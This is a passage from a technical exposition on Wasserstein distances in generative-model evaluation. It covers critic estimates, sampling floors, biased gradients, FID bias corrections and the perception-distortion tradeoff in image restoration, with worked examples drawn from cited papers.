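In the real NVP comparison, a critic trained only for evaluation ranked the likelihood-trained models plausibly, but its estimate of W1 had an unknown scale. When W1 disagrees with another score, the cause may therefore be the estimate and not the distance. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- The true distance, $W_1(p,q)$, is between the data distribution and the model distribution.
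- The batch distance, $W_1(\hat p_n,\hat q_n)$, is between $n$ real and $n$ generated examples, each with weight $1/n$. A linear program computes it exactly.
- The critic estimate is the difference between a trained network's average values on real and on generated examples.

The batch distance is on average at least as large as the true distance, because the maximisation in the dual formula can fit accidental differences between the batches. A critic whose slope never exceeds 1 gives at most the batch distance, so the two approximations tend to err in opposite directions.

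### How accurate critics are

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) computed the exact W1 between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 41.21. They then trained a critic on batches of 64 images from each set for 300,000 updates. In ordinary GAN training, the critic typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes.

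The critic used a gradient penalty, which increases the loss when the critic's slope differs from 1 and is a common replacement for limits on the weights. The penalty does not strictly limit the slope, so Stanczuk and colleagues divided the estimate by the largest slope they observed. The true maximum slope may be larger, so the corrected estimate should be too high, if anything, but it was still about ten times too small.

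Both sets contained real images, however. If they were random draws from the same collection, the true distance between their sources was zero, and the whole 41.21 came from the finite samples. A critic that had learned only general features of the images should then give a small value. The experiment shows that the critic did not compute the distance between the two sets, but it does not show that the critic underestimates the distance between different distributions. A second test used a mixture of eight Gaussians in two dimensions, and this problem affects it less because 1,000 points give a much better estimate in two dimensions. At the end of training, W1 was 6.92 times the normalised critic loss.

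A cleaner test needs pairs of different distributions with a known W1. In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022), Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev built such pairs from GAN-generated images. They chose a 1-Lipschitz function $u$ and moved each image $x$ to a point $T(x)$ along a line on which $u$ falls at rate 1, the steepest rate possible. The average distance moved is then $\mathbb E[u(x)]-\mathbb E[u(T(x))]$. By the dual formula, no transport plan can have a smaller average distance, so this is W1.

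The table compares three estimates with the true value. The learned map is a network trained to move images from one distribution to the other.

| Image pair | True W1 | Gradient-penalty critic | Batch distance, 4,096 images | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 29.66 | 66.25 | 31.16 | 24.29 |
| CIFAR-10, second | 18.82 | 36.16 | 25.34 | 23.46 |
| CelebA, first | 58.24 | 212.07 | 66.03 | 37.92 |
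| CelebA, second | 29.78 | 64.38 | 53.54 | 41.24 |

The critic's values are too large here because Korotin and colleagues did not divide them by the critic's slope. The overestimate ranges from a factor of 1.9 to 3.6, even though every critic used the same type of network. Keeping the architecture fixed, as in the real NVP comparison, therefore does not guarantee a fixed scale. The critic still ranked the distances correctly in both sets of pairs, while the learned map reversed the order on CelebA.

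GAN training uses only the critic's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each generated image. On these four pairs, the cosine similarity between the critic's gradient and the correct one was between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. For the batch distance's gradient, it was only between 0.25 and 0.78, even though the batch distance estimated W1 more accurately. A critic can therefore train a generator well while being useless for measuring W1.

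### A better estimate and blurrier faces

Stanczuk and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate estimate improves a GAN. They used the c-transform, which Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin had tried in GANs in 2019. It starts from a version of the dual formula with two functions, $f$ for real images and $g$ for generated ones, which must satisfy $f(x)+g(y)\le\|x-y\|$. For any network $f$, the largest permitted $g$ is

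$$g(y)=\min_{x}\big(\|x-y\|-f(x)\big),$$

with the minimum taken over the batch. No limit on the slope of $f$ is necessary.

On CelebA faces, the c-transform closely matched the exact distance between batches, but the generator trained with it produced very blurry faces. The gradient-penalty critic estimated the distance poorly, but its generator produced realistic faces. The loss did not fall as these faces improved, because it reflects how the generator is doing against the current critic.

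### The sampling floor

This is partly because the batch distance is a poor estimate of the true distance. It is positive even for two batches from the same distribution, and this value is called the sampling floor.

Dividing a $d$-dimensional unit cube into $n$ equal cubes gives cells with sides of length $n^{-1/d}$. Even $n$ well-spread points leave gaps of about that size, and the floor on the estimated distance also falls as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the floor takes $2^d$ times as many samples, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

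Stanczuk and colleagues tested 20 dimensions because the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and CelebA images is estimated to be around 20. They drew pairs of batches from a standard Gaussian, with up to 10,000 points each, and extrapolated the average distance between them to larger batches. Reducing that average to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than $10^{40}$. An extrapolation over sixteen orders of magnitude is not precise, but it agrees with the theoretical rate, at which a tenfold reduction takes $10^{20}$ times as much data.

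The floor limits what can be measured more than what can be learned. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (Yang, 2022) cites a result that no method of learning from $n$ examples can beat a W2 error of order $n^{-1/d}$ on every distribution in the $d$-dimensional unit cube. Under the assumptions of Yang's theory, however, models whose training stops early reach an error of order $n^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ does not depend on $d$. In high dimensions, such a model would be closer to the data distribution than its own training set is, but the floor would hide this from the batch distance.

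### Why cluster centres beat real images

The floor is lower for models with less variety, so it can affect rankings.

A small example shows this. Let the data be uniform between 0 and 1, and compare batches of two. In one dimension the optimal plan matches the smaller point with the smaller and the larger with the larger. Consider three generators:

| Generator | True W1 | Expected batch distance |
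|---|---|---|
| Perfect: two fresh draws from the data | 0 | 4/15 ≈ 0.267 |
| Always 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.125 | 19/96 ≈ 0.198 |
| Always 1/2, twice | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The perfect generator comes last because its points are random. Their scatter adds to the distance, on top of the real batch's scatter, while the other two generators add none. In one dimension, larger batches soon solve the problem. With 100 points, the perfect generator's expected batch distance is about 0.044, while the generator that repeats a single value still scores 0.25.

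In high dimensions, a batch of real data can be closer in Wasserstein distance to copies of the mean than to another real batch. Two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions are 6.25 apart on average, while a draw is on average 4.42 from the mean. Optimally matching the draws in two batches reduces the average distance between them, but only slowly as the batches grow. In an experiment with Gaussians, Stanczuk and colleagues found that copies of the mean were closer than a second real batch beyond about 15 dimensions.

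The same happened with CelebA. The average batch distance from real faces was 47.91 for copies of the average face and 39.44 for k-medians centroids, which look like blurred faces. The centroids are the $k$ points that minimise the average distance from each training image to the nearest of them. A batch of other real faces had a larger average distance than both.

Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, among all distributions on $k$ points, the k-medians centroids, weighted by the size of their clusters, have the smallest W1 from the data set. For any fixed set of $k$ points, the smallest possible W1 comes from sending every training image to its nearest point, and it equals the average distance between them. By definition, the k-medians centroids minimise this average distance.

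Training differs from the theorem because it compares two batches, both with equal weights. This can change the optimum. In the example, the best fixed pair against random pairs from the uniform distribution is 0.293 and 0.707, which is even closer to the middle than the centroids 1/4 and 3/4. This pull towards the centre may also have contributed to the clusters in Wasserstein-trained Boltzmann machines.

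### Biased gradients

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved that the sample Wasserstein loss generally has its minimum in the wrong place, even when the data are coin flips. Its error is therefore more than a constant offset, which would leave the minimum where it was.

Suppose that real tosses land heads 60% of the time and the model gives heads a probability $\theta$. With heads and tails a distance 1 apart, W1 is $|0.6-\theta|$. If each update uses one real toss, the loss is $1-\theta$ after heads and $\theta$ after tails, so its expected value is

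$$0.6(1-\theta)+0.4\,\theta=0.6-0.2\,\theta .$$

This decreases up to $\theta=1$, so training produces a coin that always lands heads. Averaging over many updates does not help, because the average gradient is wrong.

With larger batches, the expected loss is smallest at the median of the observed share of heads, when it should be smallest at the mean. If the true probability of heads is 5% and each batch has ten tosses, 60% of batches contain no heads, so the median is zero and the model learns never to produce heads. Bellemare and colleagues showed that for every batch size, the average gradient is wrong by at least $2e^{-2}\approx0.27$ for some coins. Log-likelihood does not have this problem because it is an average over individual examples. In the first case, its expected value, $0.6\ln\theta+0.4\ln(1-\theta)$, is largest at $\theta=0.6$ even with one toss per update.

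The Cramér distance, which Bellemare and colleagues proposed instead, is the integral of the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. For the coin it is $(0.6-\theta)^2$. With one toss per update, its expected value is $(0.6-\theta)^2+0.24$. The extra term does not depend on $\theta$, so the minimum stays in the right place. In several dimensions the corresponding measure is the energy distance,

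$$\mathcal E(p,q)=2\,\mathbb E\|X-Y\|-\mathbb E\|X-X'\|-\mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X,X'$ are independent real examples and $Y,Y'$ independent generated ones. The last term rewards variety in the model's output.

Bellemare and colleagues trained networks to predict a distribution over the year a song was written. Networks trained on the sample Wasserstein loss made clearly worse predictions than those trained on the Cramér distance, even when both were scored by the sample Wasserstein loss.

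### Smoothing with a correction

Entropic smoothing can remove the floor in a similar way. With $W_\kappa$ as the smoothed distance that penalises the KL divergence from the independent plan, the Sinkhorn divergence is

$$S_\kappa(p,q)=W_\kappa(p,q)-\tfrac12\big(W_\kappa(p,p)+W_\kappa(q,q)\big).$$

The subtraction makes $S_\kappa$ zero when the distributions are equal. $S_\kappa$ approaches W1 as $\kappa$ goes to zero. As $\kappa$ grows, the transport plan approaches random pairing, and $S_\kappa$ approaches half the energy distance.

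This strong-smoothing limit can be calculated for the 20-dimensional Gaussian. Two real batches of $n$ points are on average $6.25/n$ apart, or about 0.012 for 500 points. Copies of the mean score about 1.3. The real batch now scores much lower, so the false minimum at the mean has gone. Stanczuk and colleagues also found values close to zero at 500 points in their test with $\kappa=100$.

They then trained generators on CelebA with the Sinkhorn divergence, computed directly for each batch, at values of $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 100. The faces were blurry and lacked variety at every value. In *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, Huang, Berard and colleagues (2018) got similar results with a smoothed distance between batches, which produced decent but blurry MNIST digits and no meaningful CIFAR-10 images. In 2026, Ye and colleagues still describe the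 smoothed distance as an ideal loss for training deep generative models, but these image experiments are evidence against this when the cost is pixel distance.

### The choice of ground distance

Stanczuk and colleagues concluded that the remaining problem was the ground distance, the distance between individual images on which W1 is built. We can see why Euclidean pixel distance penalises small shifts so heavily from a single row of pixels in which one is white (1) and the rest are black (0), as where a thin vertical line crosses the row.

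- Moving the line by one pixel changes two pixels by 1, a distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.
- Erasing the line gives a distance of 1.
- Blurring it evenly over three pixels gives $\sqrt{4/9+1/9+1/9}\approx0.82$.

By pixel distance, the shifted line is the worst of the three, though most people would call it almost perfect. Huang and colleagues tested this on images of a thin handwritten 8 at up to 512 by 512 pixels, where two examples hardly overlap. At the highest resolution, a variational autoencoder, whose training involves pixel distances, produced blurred, grey digits. A GAN with nearly the same architecture and a Wasserstein critic produced sharp ones.

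Even with pixel distance, only the true distribution has an exact W1 of zero. But every trained model is imperfect, and the ground distance determines which imperfect model scores better. The training experiments do not fully separate the effect of the ground distance from ordinary optimisation difficulties.

Distances between neural network features, as in FID, can be insensitive to small shifts, and they miss any other difference that does not affect the features. Huang and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with critics by comparing MNIST digits with noisy copies. The value of a linear critic barely changed as the noise grew, since it depends only on the average image. A convolutional critic did detect the noise.

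The effect of the ground distance is sometimes small. Oberski, Oldenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds*, studied data on spheres and other curved spaces, where distance can follow the surface, cut straight through the surrounding space or use a flat map. The choice among these changed the value of W1 but rarely the ranking of models. Rankings differed more between W1 and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two samples. These three ground distances are similar, though, and pixel and feature distances differ much more from each other. Oberski and colleagues recommend reporting the ground distance as part of the score and using at least two types of measure. In high dimensions, MMD sometimes stopped responding to added noise, so they advise first testing its response on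 deliberately degraded samples.

### Sliced distances

Projecting the samples onto a line avoids the slow rate, because the floor of a one-dimensional W1 typically falls as $1/\sqrt n$ however many dimensions the data have. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular one, as Bischoff and colleagues explain, so a random projection shrinks a difference that lies along a single direction. If two distributions differ only by a shift of length $a$ in one of 3,072 dimensions, W2 is $a$, while the sliced W2 is $a/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $a/55$. The maximum-sliced distance is $a$, but searching for the direction with the largest distance also picks up chance differences between the samples, which raises its floor.

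Both sliced distances are lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance of the same order. *Fast Estimation of Wasserstein Distances via Regression on Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) combines them with upper bounds. An upper bound comes from sorting the projected points, pairing them in that order, and measuring how far apart the paired points are in the original space. Any pairing is a valid transport plan, so the result cannot be lower than the Wasserstein distance. A linear regression fitted on a few examples then predicts the Wasserstein distance from both kinds of bound. This takes about $n\log n$ steps, far fewer than an exact solution. For two samples, the method predicts their batch distance, so it speeds up the calculation but does not remove the floor.

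### Baselines and corrections in current use

*A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the sliced and maximum-sliced distances and the Gaussian distance between features among the empirical measures for diffusion models. Smoothing is also common. *A Unified Framework for Data-Free One-Step Sampling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) compares 2,000 generated points with 2,000 reference points. It uses a smoothed approximation for W2 and computes W1 exactly, but reports W1 only in two dimensions. *A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (2026) also uses smoothing.

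The simplest safeguard is to compute the distance between two sets of real examples of the same size and report it beside the model's score. A score well above this baseline indicates that the model's distribution differs from the data's. A score below it is a warning, since copies of the average face would also score below it on CelebA.

*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models produce random numbers, uses a variant of this idea. It pools the model's numbers with the reference numbers, splits the pool at random 999 times and calculates W1 for each split. The score is the original W1 minus the average W1 of the splits. Dividing the score by the standard deviation of the splits' W1 values gives a z-score, and a z-score near zero means the difference could be due to chance. The score is a biased estimate of the true W1, because the error of the batch distance shrinks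 when the distributions are far apart. It is better for detecting a difference than for measuring its size.

FID also has a floor, even though it uses only means and covariances. If a perfect model has $d$ independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and the real statistics are known exactly, the floor is about $d^2/(4n)$. With 2,048 features and 50,000 generated images, this is about 21. The floor scales with the variance of the features, so it differs between feature networks.

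Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian features the bias can be of order $d^2/n$, while the variance is only of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds $d$. Repeated evaluations can therefore agree closely on a value that is too high. Because the largest part of the bias is proportional to $1/n$, calculating FID at two sample sizes can cancel it. With $N$ images split into a third and two thirds, the corrected estimate is

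$$2\,\mathrm{FID}_{2N/3}-\mathrm{FID}_{N/3}.$$

This is a simple form of FID∞. Chen and colleagues developed versions that also cancel smaller terms, and tested them on seven ImageNet generators with Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP features. With Inception features, one of the new estimators was as accurate at 10,000 images as FID∞ was at 50,000. In some settings the uncorrected FID was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images.

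Finite-sample bias affects smaller evaluations more. *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates ratios of Gaussian W2 distances using 1,500 to 2,000 samples with 2,048 features. It replaces the direct estimate with the median over 200 random resamples and applies the same procedure to every model. This makes the comparison fairer, but the bias can still differ between models.

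### The critic as a measure of its own

Huang and colleagues viewed the critic's inaccuracy differently, arguing that a GAN minimises a separate measure, defined by the critic's architecture and limits, which may suit images better than W1 does. Estimating this measure takes far fewer samples. The number required for an error $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of critic parameters divided by $\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^{d+1}$ for the exact distance. The architecture also affects which images count as similar, since a convolutional critic can be insensitive to a small shift and still penalise blur.

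To test this on a rule that is easy to check, they trained models on rows of five MNIST digits that always add up to 25. The digits generated with a Wasserstein critic had sums concentrated around 25. A variational autoencoder with the same generator architecture produced sums that were more scattered and not centred on 25. The critic-trained model also covered more of the valid combinations, including ones held out from training. This is good evidence that training with a critic can teach a model a rule that barely affects pixel distances. However, the experiment compared the critic with only one kind of autoencoder, not with likelihood training in general.

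Stanczuk and colleagues agreed that good GANs do not minimise W1, but attributed part of the GANs' success to the limit on the critic's slope. In their two-dimensional tests, the limit also improved a GAN whose loss has no connection to W1. They also cited a large comparison in which the original GAN loss performed almost as well as the gradient-penalty version when its settings were well chosen.

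The distance a critic measures depends on the network, the slope limit and the length of training, so distances reported in two papers are comparable only if all of these match. The critic's distance can also miss large errors, as it did with the real NVP models whose distributions were almost infinitely thin.

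## Image restoration, where the lowest error gives the wrong distribution

In image restoration, reconstruction error and Wasserstein distance can disagree even when both are computed exactly, so small samples and weak critics are not the only possible causes of disagreement.

Noise, blur, missing pixels or downscaling turn an original image $X$ into a degraded version $Y$. A restoration algorithm receives only $Y$ and returns an estimate $\hat X$, possibly using some randomness. Restoration researchers call the reconstruction error, here $\mathbb E\|X-\hat X\|^2$, distortion, and the distance between the distributions of $\hat X$ and $X$ perception. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, justify the name "perception" with a guessing game. An ideal observer sees either a real or a restored image, with equal probability, and guesses which it is. The probability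 of a correct guess is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions.

### Why the best guess is blurred

Recall that the estimate with the least mean squared error is the average of the possible originals, or posterior mean, $X^*=\mathbb E[X\,|\,Y]$.

In an example from Blau and Michaeli, $X$ is −1, 0 or 1, and $Y$ is $X$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the three values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the posterior mean at $Y=1$ is about 0.60, a value that $X$ never takes. Similarly, when they added noise to purely black and white MNIST digits, the posterior mean was a blurry grey mixture of digits.

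Averaging also removes variation, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}(X^*)+\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(X\,|\,Y)].$$

The last term is the variation in $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The posterior mean lacks this variation, and Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) say in *Flow Map Denoisers* that this partly explains why such restorations are smooth and low in contrast.

Choosing the most probable original avoids averaging but also gives the wrong distribution. In the three-value example, this rule always gives −1 or 1, although $X$ is 0 a fifth of the time. In the MNIST experiment, about one image in eleven was blank, and as the noise increased, the most probable original was increasingly often the blank one.

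### The trade-off for any measure of error

Blau and Michaeli considered the smallest distance between distributions that any algorithm can reach if its average error is at most some limit. They proved that this smallest distance never increases as the limit is relaxed, because a looser limit only adds algorithms to choose from. They also proved that it is a convex function of the limit if the distance measure is convex in its second argument, as the KL divergence and total variation are. This follows because choosing at random between two algorithms gives the average of their errors and at most the average of their distances.

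These results hold for every measure of error, including distances between neural network features. On their own they would allow a flat curve, meaning no conflict between low error and the right distribution, but a further theorem makes that unlikely. If $Y$ loses information and only one algorithm minimises the error, then even if that algorithm's output has the right distribution, an arbitrarily small change to the problem can make the distribution wrong. Minimising such a measure therefore cannot be relied on to produce the right distribution across noise levels and tasks.

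Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs by a factor of four. They measured error in six ways and naturalness with NIQE, a score based on the statistics of natural images. Whichever error measure they used, no algorithm had both a very low error and a very good NIQE score. The theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove that no algorithm could achieve both. Algorithms far from achieving both can still improve on both scores at once, so a lower error does not always come with a worse distribution.

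### The exact law for squared error and W2

Freirich and colleagues found the whole curve for the case where the error is mean squared error and the distance is W2. Let $D^*$ be the error of the posterior mean and $P^*$ the W2 distance between its distribution and that of the originals. The smallest error possible with a W2 distance of at most $P$ is

$$D(P)=D^*+\big[(P^*-P)_+\big]^2,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof has four steps.

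1. The error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\|X-\hat X\|^2=D^*+\mathbb E\|\hat X-X^*\|^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because, given $Y$, $\hat X$ carries no further information about $X$ and $X-X^*$ has mean zero. No algorithm can change the first part of the error.

2. For a given distribution of $\hat X$, the smallest possible second part is the squared W2 distance between the distributions of $\hat X$ and $X^*$, by the definition of W2. An algorithm can reach it by computing $X^*$ and then moving it according to the optimal transport plan. The problem is now a projection: among all distributions within a distance $P$ of the real one, find the nearest to that of the posterior mean.

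3. The triangle inequality gives a lower bound. The distributions of $X$ and $X^*$ are $P^*$ apart, so a distribution within $P$ of the first must be at least $P^*-P$ from the second.

4. An average of two estimates reaches the bound. Let $\hat X_0$ be the result of moving $X^*$ all the way to the real distribution by the optimal plan, and take

$$\hat X_P=\Big(1-\frac{P}{P^*}\Big)\hat X_0+\frac{P}{P^*}X^* .$$

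Its root mean squared distance is $P^*-P$ from $X^*$ and $P$ from $\hat X_0$, which has the right distribution.

The result holds for any distributions with finite means and variances, so $D^*$ and $P^*$ are enough to draw the curve. Because the curve is quadratic, the first improvements in the distribution add little error. Halving the W2 distance of the posterior mean adds only a quarter of the extra error that a perfect distribution requires.

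### A Gaussian example

Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian and let $Y=X+N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The variance of $Y$ is 2, and the posterior mean is $X^*=Y/2$. Its error is

$$D^*=\mathbb E\big(X-\tfrac12(X+N)\big)^2=\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.5 .$$

The standard deviation of $Y/2$ is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, when it should be 1. For Gaussians with the same mean, W2 is the difference between the standard deviations, so $P^*=1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$. The law then gives

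$$D(0)=0.5+0.293^2\approx0.586 .$$

The estimate $\hat X_0=Y/\sqrt2$ achieves this by scaling up the posterior mean until its standard deviation is 1. Direct calculation confirms that its error is $1+1-2/\sqrt2\approx0.586$.

Posterior sampling instead draws a random value from the distribution of $X$ given $Y$, which here is a Gaussian with mean $Y/2$ and variance 0.5. This also gives the right overall distribution, but its error is 1.0. The table compares these estimates with three others. The KL divergence is from the originals to the estimates, the direction that test log-likelihood measures.

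| Estimate | Mean squared error | W2 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $Y/2$ | 0.500 | 0.293 | 0.153 |
| Average of $Y/2$ and $Y/\sqrt2$ | 0.521 | 0.146 | 0.028 |
| Stretched posterior mean, $Y/\sqrt2$ | 0.586 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior sample | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh standard Gaussian, ignoring $Y$ | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y$ itself, unrestored | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.097 |

W2 and KL divergence also rank the first and last rows differently. The posterior mean has a better distribution than the noisy input under W2 but a worse one under KL divergence, because the posterior mean's distribution is too narrow, the noisy input's is too wide, and KL divergence penalises narrowness more heavily. It also heavily penalised the thin distributions of the critic-trained real NVPs.

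### At most twice the minimum error

A restoration method can match the distribution of the original images exactly with at most twice the minimum squared error. Blau and Michaeli proved this using posterior sampling. Given $Y$, the sample and the original are independent draws from the same distribution, so each has a mean squared distance of $D^*$ from the posterior mean. By the first step of the proof above, the total error is $2D^*$. Restoration papers usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which higher is better. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels (dB).

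Posterior sampling usually costs more than necessary. In the Gaussian example, the ratio of the lowest error with a perfect distribution to the minimum error is

$$\frac{D(0)}{D^*}=\frac{2}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. With noise of variance 1, $\rho$ is 0.707 and the ratio is 1.17. With noise of variance 99, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the ratio is 1.82. It reaches 2 only when $Y$ contains no information about $X$, as with the coin in the first section.

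For Gaussian data in many dimensions, Freirich and colleagues show that posterior sampling is optimal if $Y$ determines some directions of $X$ perfectly and contains no information about the rest. They consider this unlikely in practice, since most degradations leave partial information about many directions.

### Super-resolution by averaging two networks

The last step of the proof suggests that averaging the images from a low-error network and a network with realistic output, pixel by pixel, should produce good compromises without further training. Freirich and colleagues tested this on the 100 photographs of the BSD100 collection, which they shrank by a factor of four and restored with 12 algorithms. They averaged the output of EDSR, which had the lowest error, with that of ESRGAN, a network trained partly as a GAN.

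Because they could not calculate W2 between distributions of whole photographs, they cut the photographs into about 1.6 million patches of 9 by 9 pixels and applied the Gaussian formula to the patches' means and covariances. The table compares two of the averages with two versions of SRGAN, an earlier GAN-based network.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Patch distance |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN, feature-based error | 18.09 | 5.03 |
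| 12% EDSR, 88% ESRGAN | 18.15 | 2.48 |
| SRGAN, squared error | 16.94 | 5.88 |
| 30% EDSR, 70% ESRGAN | 16.82 | 4.15 |

The first average halves the patch distance with almost the same error, and the second beats its SRGAN counterpart on both measures. The patch distance is only a lower bound on W2 between patches, and it does not reflect mistakes in structures larger than nine pixels. The experiment therefore supports averaging but does not measure how close the results are to the true curve.

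Averaging the posterior mean with a realistic estimate is optimal only if that estimate has the lowest error possible with a perfect distribution. In the Gaussian example, the average of the posterior mean and a posterior sample has an error of 0.625 and a W2 of 0.209. The average of $Y/2$ and $Y/\sqrt2$ is better on both, at 0.521 and 0.146.

### Restoration with diffusion and flow models

Many recent restoration methods use diffusion models to approximate posterior sampling. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, aimed for $\hat X_0$ instead. They trained one network to predict the posterior mean, then a second to move these predictions towards real images along paths that are as straight as possible, which approximates the optimal transport plan. They proved that, in the ideal case, the result has the right distribution and an error no larger than that of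 posterior sampling. In the Gaussian example, the result is exactly $Y/\sqrt2$.

On CelebA-Test, a benchmark of degraded face photographs, their method had the best FID (37.46) and the best PSNR (26.37 dB) of 11 methods. The diffusion-based DifFace came close on FID, with 38.43, but its PSNR of 24.80 dB corresponds to about 44% more squared error. Other methods did better on some of the remaining scores, including NIQE.

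Other work moves along the trade-off with a single trained model. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, scale the random noise that a diffusion model adds at each sampling step. With no noise, the result approaches the posterior mean, and with full noise it is a posterior sample. They proved that this is optimal for Gaussian posteriors, but for a stricter version of the problem, in which the estimates must have the right distribution for each individual $Y$. If the posterior has total variance $v$, the law becomes

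$$D(P)=v+\big[(\sqrt v-P)_+\big]^2,$$

where $P$ is now the W2 distance from the posterior. At $P=0$ the error is $2v$, so a perfect result always costs exactly twice the minimum.

The estimate $Y/\sqrt2$ is always the same for a given $Y$, so it does not show how uncertain the restoration is, while repeated posterior samples show the range of possible originals. FID cannot distinguish the two methods because it compares only the overall collections of restored and real images.

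Zilberstein and colleagues work on the original version with a flow map. An ordinary flow model learns the velocity at which an image should change at each moment as it goes from pure noise at time 0 to a clean image at time 1. A flow map $v(x,s,t)$ gives the average velocity between two times $s$ and $t$. To denoise an image $x$ from time $s$, they calculate

$$x+(1-s)\,v(x,s,t).$$

With $t=s$, this is the posterior mean. With $t=1$, it is the end point of the flow, which follows the data distribution. Values of $t$ in between give compromises, which provably lie on the optimal curve if the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. If the variances differ between directions, only $t=s$ and $t=1$ are guaranteed to be optimal. In the example above, which corresponds to $s=0.5$, setting $t=0.75$ gives the estimate $0.618\,Y$, with an error of 0.528 and a W2 of 0.126.

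For other kinds of degradation, they alternate this denoiser with steps that pull the image towards agreement with $Y$. On animal photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, moving from $t=s$ to $t=1$ lowered the FID from 13.49 to 9.11. It also lowered the PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB, which means about 50% more squared error. The control worked less smoothly when the missing pixels formed one large square, because the curve reversed direction near $t=1$. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs, compared with four days for an ordinary flow model.

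In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues estimate the most probable original, add noise to the estimate, and remove the noise by posterior sampling. Adding more noise should improve the distribution but increase the error. The table shows their results on 100 photographs.

| Task | PSNR, FID without the second stage | PSNR, FID with it |
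|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by a factor of four | 25.03 dB, 107.57 | 24.49 dB, 87.20 |
| Filling in a random half of the pixels | 28.14 dB, 61.35 | 27.22 dB, 92.23 |

The first task shows the expected tradeoff, but on the second both scores got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low noise in $Y$, which leaves few plausible originals. The exact law supports this explanation because $P^*$ squared is at most $D^*$. When the minimum error is small, improving the distribution can gain little, and errors in the sampler can easily outweigh that gain. FIDs from only 100 images are also strongly biased, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

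The same approach extends to compression, where $Y$ is a code and its length must be balanced against both the error and the match to the data distribution. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) adjusts a diffusion model's sampling with one parameter and shows that, for a Gaussian source, this achieves the optimal trade-off between reducing error and matching the distribution.

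### Where the law stops

The quadratic formula applies only to mean squared error and W2. With other measures, the general theorem guarantees a trade-off but does not specify its shape, so a plot of PSNR against FID may not follow the formula. W2 on pixels has the weaknesses described earlier, and a small W2 does not guarantee that people will think the images look natural.

Matching the distribution perfectly does not make individual restorations more accurate. In the Gaussian example, $Y/\sqrt2$ contains the same information as the best guess, $Y/2$, but its values are all 41% further from zero. Likewise, a restored photograph can contain sharp details that were not in the original. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy may matter more than looking natural.

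The conflict also depends on $Y$ having lost information. If $Y$ determines $X$ completely, the posterior mean is $X$ itself, so $D^*$ and $P^*$ are both zero and one algorithm is best on both scores. A lossless image file is an example, and so are the codes of an invertible network such as real NVP. Blau and Michaeli repeat this condition in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019), limiting the conflict to degradations that cannot be inverted. The autoencoders inside image generators usually lose information, as Vallaeys, Verbeek and Cord point out in *SSDD* (2025), so their decoders face the same trade-off.

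## Autoencoders, where better reconstruction can mean worse generation

A restoration algorithm always starts from a degraded version of a real image, whereas the decoder in an image generator mostly receives codes that did not come from any real image.

### Two sets of codes

A variational autoencoder draws codes from a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, called the prior. Most current image generators learn the distribution of codes with a second model. Latent diffusion, the most common version, has four steps:

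1. Train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct images.
2. Freeze the encoder and use it to turn every training image into a code.
3. Train a diffusion model on these codes.
4. To generate an image, let the diffusion model turn noise into a new code, and decode it.

Reconstruction error tests the decoder only on codes that the encoder makes from real images. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of these codes, and $\pi$ the distribution of codes drawn during generation. Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, note that training for reconstruction alone scatters the codes from $\rho$ in separate zones, with "holes" between them where the decoder has had no training. If $\pi$ puts probability in the holes, reconstruction error does not measure what the decoder will produce there.

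### The identity behind Wasserstein autoencoders

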